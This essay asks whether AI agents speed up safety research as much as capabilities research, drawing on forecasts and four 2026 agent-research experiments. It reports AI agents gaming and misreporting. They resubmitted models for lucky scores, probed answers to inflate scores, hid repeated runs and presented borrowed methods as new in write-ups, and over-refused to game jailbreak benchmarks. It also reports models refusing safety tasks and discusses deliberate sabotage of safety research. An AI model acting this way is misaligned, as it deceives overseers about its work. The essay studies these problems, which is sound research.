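None of these measures tracks progress in safety research. Anthropic's index combines tests of what models can do. Merged code is counted the same way whether it speeds up a training system or improves a test for deception, and staff who say they work twelve times faster may be working on capabilities or safety.

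METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Good oversight makes today's agents safer to use, and safety researchers need computing power, but measuring these two things doesn't show how much closer those researchers are to making the next generation safe.

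METR's assessment doesn't estimate how fast safety research is going. This omission matters because METR's range for capabilities research is so wide. In the earlier worked example, safety research could still be ready in time if both kinds of research went 1.3 times as fast, but not if both went two or three times as fast. METR wouldn't be surprised if capabilities research were going at close to any of those three speeds.

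## Whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how its researchers use AI agents, OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities. Without a figure for the speed of safety research, people have to compare what the two kinds of research involve. Capabilities research has clearer measures of success, so AI agents can do more of it, but safety research depends less on scarce computing power, so extra labour may achieve more there.

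### Clear scores

A researcher who changes how a model is trained can often see within days whether the change helped. One standard measure is perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Comparing two perplexity figures takes no expert judgement, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep those that lower the number. Developers can also train agents on such tasks by rewarding attempts that improve the score, so agents tend to improve fastest at work that already has a score.

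Safety researchers often first have to decide what to measure. Suppose a new training method cuts the rate at which a model deceives its testers from 20% to 2%. The model may have become more honest, or it may now deceive people in ways the test misses. The score is the same in both cases, and telling them apart is the difficult part of the research. Chan and colleagues point out that this is even harder when AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

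Capabilities scores can mislead too, for instance when benchmark questions leak into the training data, but a company that overrates its model's abilities soon finds out from its customers. It may not discover that it has overrated the model's motives until the model is powerful enough to do serious harm.

Capabilities research also contains more routine engineering, though some engineering is hard for agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

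Agents also do little of the planning. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that coding agents produced for researchers. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If safety researchers spend more of their time deciding what to investigate than capabilities researchers do, these agents help them less.

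### Scarce computing power

The opposing argument is that capabilities researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A new training method has to work at large scale, and testing that can take a great many chips, so ten times as many ideas are of limited use to a team without the chips to test more of them. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

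Much safety research needs less computing power than capabilities research. Theorists need hardly any, and interpretability researchers can study a model that somebody else has already trained. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train a model for only about thirty minutes at a time on a single chip. They say researchers' time still limits this kind of work, because somebody has to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix works elsewhere without damaging the model's other abilities. Where that is true, doubling the labour should nearly double the results.

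Safety research may need fewer chips than capabilities research, but this advantage shrinks when AI agents do the work, because safety teams then need many more chips than before to run the agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. A company that gave its safety researchers this much help would have to take the computing power from something else.

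Human judgement may be even scarcer. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two ways people and AI might combine their work. In the additive model, people do some of the research, AI does the rest, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge what AI does, so the result depends on AI's output multiplied by people's understanding. If AI does nine times as much research as people, doubling the human contribution raises the total by only a tenth in the additive model but doubles it in the multiplicative model.

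On the multiplicative view, a field with few experienced people gets less from its agents, and safety research done today is partly training for the people who will supervise AI later. One commenter doubted that supervision would be the bottleneck for long, and expected the limit to be whether people could safely run the most capable models at all. Another found language models useful only for questions that the commenter could almost answer already, because convincing wrong answers to other questions were too hard to spot.

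### A forecast for ten research areas

In January 2026, the safety researcher Jan Wehner tried to weigh these considerations. He asked in what order areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speed-up, meaning that AI help would let a field make ten years' progress in one year. Other forecasters had treated AI research as a single category.

Wehner chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means AI should be able to speed up the area more easily. He combined his ratings with those of three AI models and gave his own more weight. The averages below are calculated from his published ratings.

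| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success or failure | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate the area | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk that AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
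| Papers and code for AI to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Four of the five capabilities areas scored higher than every safety area. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scored highest (7.35), followed by the efficiency of training and running models (7.09), data generation (6.22) and post-training (6.21), the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Better pre-training methods, the fifth capabilities area, scored only 5.37 because testing them takes so much computing power. The highest-scoring safety areas were tests for dangerous abilities (5.93), AI control (5.78) and interpretability (5.53). The lowest were scalable oversight (4.76), which looks for ways to supervise AI on work too hard for people to judge unaided, and alignment theory (4.04).

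Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and says that he is quite uncertain about the weights and that his conclusions are sensitive to them. Clear feedback gives capabilities research its largest advantage, but computing power, which favors safety research, cancels most of it, so the less heavily weighted factors decide the result. If the averages were recalculated without the feedback factor, they would be almost equal, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. Raising the weight of computing power from 2.5 to 5.4 would make them equal. If all seven factors had the same weight, however, capabilities research would lead by 2.7 points instead of 1.2.

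The lead is therefore fairly robust, but nobody can convert 1.2 points into months. Wehner also left out how easily many agents can share work, how often it must wait for people, and whether researchers will move between fields.

Another problem is that adding up the factors lets a high rating on one offset low ratings on others. Alignment theory gets more than 70% of its score from needing almost no computing power, which helps only if AI can do the theory. Wehner rates the field at 1.5 for insight and 1.4 for feedback, so extra AI labour might achieve very little there. If a low rating on one factor can hold back a whole field, multiplying the factors would be more realistic. Alignment theory would then be even further behind, and pre-training would also do worse.

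Readers disputed some of the factors. One commenter argued that the risk of sabotage shouldn't go into an average, because AI systems either will or won't be secretly working against their developers. If they aren't, safety research might speed up about as much as capabilities research, but if they are, capabilities will come first. Wehner agreed that a better model would treat the cases separately, and halved the factor's weight. His conclusion stays the same without that factor, though the lead falls to 0.9 points.

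The same commenter's more serious objection was that capabilities researchers would lose some of their clear feedback once AI can do most tasks that take a week. Developers then couldn't tell whether a new model is better unless they ran very long tests or found a quick substitute. Safety researchers have always had to use quicker substitutes, since the natural test of a model's motives would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. The commenter made an exception for efficiency research, where the model's abilities stay the same, and for pre-training, where perplexity is still a good guide.

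Another commenter pointed out that some research needs quantity more than quality. People who study AI control can use thousands of examples of an AI hiding a back door in a program, even if the tricks would fool only an amateur, but thousands of mediocre ideas about pre-training are much less useful. Wehner accepted this as a possible eighth factor. He thought it would help AI control and tests for dangerous abilities, but also data generation, which he counts as capabilities research.

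### Three types of alignment work

An average speedup for a whole field hides differences within it. An interpretability project, for example, involves both running experiments and deciding what counts as a good explanation. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment by type of work instead.

Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments, such as tests of which training methods improve a model's score on an alignment benchmark. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to do a lot of this fairly soon, because it requires almost the same abilities as capabilities research, which companies are already trying to automate. For the same reason, he sees no great need for safety researchers to speed up this automation. His forecast doesn't cover designing the benchmarks, which is often the hardest part.

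He counts that as conceptual alignment research, work on what people should aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. This will be harder to automate, because there is no reliable sign of progress to train AI on. Cotton-Barratt thinks it would probably be good to automate conceptual research sooner, although this could also help people develop dangerous technologies. He thinks that if AI did this research well, the alignment problem would be approximately solved, because the same AI could help prepare for automating everything else.

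Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering, and empirical research to science. AI could, for instance, check training data for harmful lessons or supervise a model while it trains. Developers already do a form of this when they have an AI grade a model's answers for properties such as honesty and train the model on the grades. In the most ambitious version, an AI that already cares about being aligned would consider changes to itself and help choose those that make it more aligned. But people would find it hard to confirm that its motives were good enough to start with.

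If Cotton-Barratt is right, safety researchers will soon be able to run far more experiments without getting much better advice about which ones to run. He therefore wants people to work more on specifying what the experiments should measure. Empirical and direct work might keep AI safe long enough to automate conceptual research, but methods that work on one generation of models could fail on the next.

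*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by Carlsmith, makes much the same distinction between empirical and conceptual research. In reply to a reader, Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research may very possibly be "inherently easier to automate" than alignment research.

Another reader thought he underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The reader had tried to find out how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and found very different figures. Repeating the measurements doesn't help much if nobody has worked out why they differ. If alignment experiments are often like this, even empirical research will need a lot of conceptual work.

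In a moderate scenario, David Demitri Africa expects that by mid-2027 researchers will be able to delegate open-ended empirical work that takes about a week to AI agents, but not a full research cycle.

### Tasks with a single score

Safety researchers can get better feedback by turning more problems into tasks with a single score. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team looks for it. The first team knows what the flaw is, so it can grade every attempt. frmsaul notes that people can delegate such tasks even to an AI they don't fully trust, because anyone can check the result.

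AI companies already build or buy tasks of this kind and measure how well their models do on them. At least two small data companies specialise in them. But researchers can't turn every problem into such a task. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They contrast these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

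Tasks with known answers are easy to score, but having a known answer can also make a task unrealistic. In an auditing game, people plant a flaw in a model for others to find. Nobody knows whether a real model has a flaw, and one that arose by accident may look quite different from a planted one.

Optimizing for a score can also lead research in the wrong direction. Cotton-Barratt thinks people may turn out to be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. An agent that maximizes the best available score might then produce a less aligned model than a team that follows its best guess about how to train one. The risk grows with the number of methods tried, so an agent that tries ten thousand is more likely than a person who tries ten to find one that scores well without producing an aligned model.

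### A break-even example

The effects of better feedback and scarcer computing power can be combined in a simplified version of the formula used earlier for capabilities research:

progress speed-up = (labour uplift)^(labour's share of the work)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI gives capabilities researchers a labour uplift of 10, and labour's share of capabilities research is 0.5. Their research then goes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast. Suppose labour's share of safety research is 0.8, because it needs less computing power. With the same uplift of 10, safety research goes 6.3 times as fast. But if poor feedback limits the uplift in safety to 3, safety research goes only 2.4 times as fast and falls behind capabilities research.

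Safety research keeps pace with capabilities research if AI multiplies its researchers' labour by more than 10^(0.5/0.8), or about 4.2. On these assumptions, safety researchers could get less than half as much help from AI as capabilities researchers and still keep up. The threshold depends heavily on labour's share of safety research, which nobody has measured.

| Labour's share of safety research | Labour uplift needed to match a capabilities speed-up of 3.2 times |
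|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 |

Better agents won't necessarily raise the uplift far enough. Kwa points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can't raise output beyond a certain limit. Suppose safety researchers must spend a third of their working time judging results without AI help. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the labour uplift couldn't exceed 3. For the uplift to pass 4.2, this unaided work would have to take less than about 24% of their original working time.

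Safety may also be late even if its research keeps pace with capabilities research. In the earlier worked example, dangerous AI was ten years away, and safety needed six years of research plus three years that nobody could shorten. If both kinds of research have an uplift of 10, dangerous AI arrives after about 3.2 years and safety is ready after about 4 (6/6.3 + 3). Safety is more than nine months late, even though safety research goes twice as fast as capabilities research.

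This may be too pessimistic, because faster capabilities research doesn't speed up all of AI progress. If a third of that progress comes from scaling up training runs, which goes no faster than before, as Redwood Research assumes, AI progress overall is about 2.4 times as fast. Dangerous AI then arrives after about 4.1 years, and safety is ready less than two months earlier. The uplift that safety research needs to match the pace of AI progress also falls, from 4.2 to about 3.1.

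### Measuring the difference

Companies could replace some of these guesses with data. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures of AI R&D automation and singled out three for comparing safety with capabilities research.

Companies could test AI on tasks from safety and capabilities research and see where its scores rise faster. These tests cost little to run, but most existing ones cover software engineering, so somebody would have to write more safety tasks first. Randomised trials that compare people alone, AI alone and people using AI on both kinds of task would give better evidence, but they cost much more and need skilled participants. Companies could also ask their safety and pre-training teams how much AI has raised their productivity and compare the answers. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with the tests and the surveys.

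METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff surveys apply here too, since people are bad at estimating their own productivity gains. But if safety and capabilities teams overestimate their gains by the same proportion, the ratio of those gains is still right. A worse problem is that people may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, so the teams that have automated the most may underreport their gains.

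There seems to be no published comparison of the two fields on any of these measures. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial that comes fairly close to what Chan and colleagues have in mind. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The trial doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and its task, making training more efficient, is capabilities research. Researchers could run the same kind of trial on any safety task with a clear score.

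OpenAI's September figures cover its whole research organisation and don't separate safety from capabilities. Its second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, adds data on how researchers spend their time and what they think of AI, both of which are on Chan and colleagues' list. Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", but Cotra explains that it depends on whether the pace of capabilities progress has doubled and whether AI is plausibly the cause. The company could therefore cross it without anyone knowing whether safety research had sped up.

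Even a good comparison would probably overstate how much AI speeds up safety research, because its designers will choose safety tasks with clear scores, which are the tasks AI helps with most. A fair comparison would have to include conceptual work. Experienced researchers could grade that work without knowing whether AI had helped, although they would often disagree about the grades.

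## What happened when AI agents were given research to do

In 2026, four teams gave AI agents whole research problems, chips and several days to work, and reported how far the agents got. Anthropic ran two of the experiments, both on safety problems. Epoch AI ran one on capabilities research, and a group led from Princeton University gave its agents two questions from unpublished papers.

### Ten alignment failures

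In the larger of Anthropic's studies, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception (making a false statement under pressure despite having the correct information), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and leaking private information.

For each failure, four AI "librarians" first surveyed published work and wrote up its methods as recipes. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before it knew the outcome. Another AI system checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and posted the result. The agents knew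 which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. The rules forbade training the model to copy a stronger one.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how far a method moved the model towards a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% on a benchmark has closed three quarters of its gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

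Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the models had really changed or had only learned to do well on those benchmarks. On another benchmark, hidden from the agents, models retrained with the top method did better than the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits with Petri, a tool that has one AI model try to provoke another into misbehaving, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison.

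The audits also suggest that much of the searching achieved little. Petri grades behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, one of the weakest methods scored 8.1, a middling one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. So the winner beat the middling method on the benchmark but didn't make the model any more honest in the audits. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures. They suggest several explanations for the result, including that such small models may have had little room left to improve.

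The agents also needed to work on several benchmarks at once. When a team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document that hijack the model reading it), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two benchmarks the team hadn't worked on, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap and made the model worse (−11.9%), respectively. Agents that worked on a single jailbreak benchmark found that they could easily score well by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On one such benchmark, the methods that researchers rejected for this reason closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted.

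The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check was loose enough to allow a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance can't easily explain all ten. The methods probably achieved some of their gain in safety by making the models less useful.

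### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to design a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

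On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. This overstates the agents' advantage because it compares the best of their many attempts with the average of six proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. The two methods shared a central idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

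The researchers also had to submit their ideas without testing them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A few hours of trial and error might have fixed some of those ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so luck helped them too. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points (an invented figure), the best would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

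The difference in cost is easier to accept. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new teams of agents a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 teams that chose their own direction. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people, not the agents, had already done most of the conceptual work, in Cotton-Barratt's sense, by choosing the failures, picking the benchmarks, inspecting sample questions and answers by hand, and writing the rules.

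The agents were rarely original either. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. When the researchers required two teams to submit only methods that an AI judge rated surprising, the winning method did much better in the power-seeking audits and worse in the sycophancy ones. The agents mostly contributed by trying a great many variations of known methods.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents had imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods came from cheating, though the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

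### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the stepwise plan, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained only about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

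That is an impressive result for two and a half days' work, but the step between generations was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and the early Opus 158. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same kind of audit that the researchers used to measure its success. Anthropic's usual training has to deal with many more problems than these ten, so the efficiency figure compares a narrow task with a broad one.

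Nobody checked whether the improvements in any of these models would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In a later version, Chen and colleagues dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

They also explain why success on these ten failures might not last. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing one fix would take days instead of half an hour. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

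### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the single problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers.

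Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents worked a total of 800 hours, about seven times what two people would work in seven eight-hour days.

Not all the methods worked outside the original experiment. The best one also worked for judging answers to mathematics and programming problems. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model already being fairly good at the task. The team then tried a third method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented it poorly, since they tried only one simple way of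 getting the model to state its preferences. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they found the correct ones by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

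Human guidance helped more here than in the later study. The search was faster and reached better results when each agent started from a different broad direction, because agents otherwise converged on a few approaches. Detailed ideas chosen in advance worsened the results, which fits Chen and colleagues' later finding that specific human proposals didn't help. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can safely work towards.

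### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI set a harder test for capabilities research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment on whether AI can discover a new training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human-invented method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They were told to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

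Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. At equal training time, and without changes that fell outside the task, the method achieved 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest, which was also the most common form of cheating in Chen and colleagues' study. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. In their write-ups, both models also presented borrowed or useless mechanisms as new. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such work carefully,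 which reduces the benefit of having AI do it.

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Owen and Bye had finished. Both had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, so for them the task was closer to rebuilding a known method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, so having the right idea was not enough to make it work as well as its inventors had.

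The standard was demanding. Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and many human teams given the same task and chips might also have failed to match it.

### Two unpublished questions

Instead of using a benchmark, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would any conference submission.

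One of the two questions came from the UK's AI Security Institute and was close to alignment research. It was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble its training data.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

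Both reviewers thought the agents had started well, with ideas similar to the reviewers' own early ones. The trouble began when the first experiments failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data, then spent most of the remaining time arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half their money unspent.

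Each agent could also ask an AI reviewer for criticism. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never accepted a paper, and it found many of the flaws that human experts found later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to score and train agents' research judgement. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers to test this on, both bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

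The agents were more honest than those in the other experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and saw the agents drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and each had already answered the question in their own way. The agents had to submit something, even if they had nothing worth reporting. Some of the project's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the problem was peculiar to one model, the team gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed in much the same way, although it ran out of money in just over two days instead of leaving it unspent. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also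 have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

### Why the results don't give a ratio

The four experiments differ in what the agents had to beat and in how much originality they needed.

| Experiment | What the agents had to beat | Was a known method enough? | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ideas that researchers couldn't test | Yes | Benchmarks and audits |
| Wen and colleagues | A week's tuning of published methods | Yes, if it scored well | One score |
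| Owen and Bye | A successful new method | No | Scores, corrected by people |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The standard of a leading conference | No | Experts' judgement |

How well agents did depended more on the kind of task than on the field. In both fields, they did well when they could quickly see from a score whether a change had helped. Kirgis and colleagues list several such successes in capabilities research, including agents that beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. Agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, both on the persona question and on the one about tables.

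The agents in Epoch AI's test failed even though it had a clear score. A score helps an agent choose among methods it can already come up with. Anthropic's agents could succeed by applying known techniques to small models with much room for improvement, while Epoch AI's started from a strong method and had to find a better one. Safety research may offer more easy gains like Anthropic's for now, because fewer people have worked on it, but agents will use them up.

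The 85% from the deception experiment is a share of the distance to a perfect score, while the 15% from Epoch AI's is a share of what one human method, SDPO, gained. The two figures therefore don't show that agents help safety research almost six times as much. If the deception result were measured against the best human proposal, since Epoch AI's test also used human work as its baseline, it would be about 120%. That figure still isn't comparable with the 15%, because the human proposal was an untested idea and SDPO was a finished method that worked.

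These percentages don't measure speed either. Of the four experiments, Anthropic's comes closest to comparing working times. Its agents took 6.4 hours to overtake people who had spent up to eight, but that excludes the time researchers spent preparing the benchmarks and rules. The agents in Epoch AI's test never reached the target, so they have no completion time to compare. All four teams also tested agents working largely alone, whereas researchers at AI companies direct their agents and step in when something goes wrong. With that supervision, an agent that can't finish a project by itself may still save a researcher weeks.

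The choice of tasks would also distort any ratio. Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had good benchmarks, while Kirgis and colleagues picked questions that had none. If the two groups had swapped fields but kept their methods, capabilities research might have looked easier to automate.

Any fair comparison would also have to be done quickly, before newer models made it out of date. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI needs for this kind of research are also getting harder to measure.

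## Whether safety research done by AI can be trusted

The four teams could check their agents' work because there wasn't much of it. Even so, Epoch AI's staff found write-ups that overstated the results. If agents come to do most safety research, there will be far more work, and people will have to decide how much of it to believe.

Suppose a safety team used to produce ten results a year, nine of them correct, and with AI agents it produces a hundred, eighty of them correct. The team now has almost nine times as many true results, but it also has twenty false ones instead of one, and doesn't know which they are. Carlsmith points out that such a mistake in capabilities research may waste a training run, whereas a critical flaw in the case for a model's safety may leave the company no second chance. Enough false results could lead a company to overestimate its safety range and go ahead when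 it should have waited.

### Three objections

Carlsmith names three core objections to relying on AI for safety work. First, people may be unable to tell whether the work is good, which would keep them from getting good work even from an AI capable of it. Second, an AI that seeks power may deliberately do safety work badly, while doing capabilities work well, to keep people from controlling it. Third, any AI able to help may also be able to overpower humanity, so people would have to align it first, which is the ordering problem again. A commenter objected that this list sorts the worries people voice about AI, which may not match the ways future AI goes wrong. Carlsmith acknowledged this risk.

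Whether an AI is too dangerous to use is a separate question from whether its work is good. When people discuss quality, they often don't distinguish honest error from sabotage. An AI with no hidden aims can still mislead them badly. It may tell reviewers what they want to hear, cheat on the measure they use to grade it, or hand in work they don't know how to judge.

Catching sabotage requires much stricter checks than catching honest mistakes. Carlsmith compares it to reviewing an employee's code, where a process that catches innocent bugs may miss the ones the employee is trying to hide. Physicists and biologists have a good record of correcting each other's mistakes, but they have rarely had to do so while many of their colleagues were trying to undermine the field. An AI can also sabotage research by withholding its best ideas, and inspecting the work it hands in won't reveal them.

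There is little sign of sabotage so far. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed attempts to undermine safety research. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety-relevant tasks. People can see a refusal, but if a model turns down safety work and accepts capabilities work, safety still falls behind even without sabotage. The result is reassuring about those four models, but it can't rule out sabotage that the researchers failed to notice.

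### Why honest errors could be enough

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026), leaves sabotage out of its argument. It examines a version of the stepwise plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, developers put to work the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

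Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will fail to align the next generation of AI but believe they have succeeded. This worries them more than the possibility that nobody finds a way to align it, in which case people would at least know that the plan had failed. They think two steps in the assessment make the false belief likely.

One step is measurement. Researchers can't safely test a model's motives directly, so they measure proxies. They test whether the model is honest, run experiments on deliberately flawed models, or train probes to read signs of deception from a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much can be inferred about the model's motives from a good result on the proxy. The other step is pooling many such uncertain results into a single probability.

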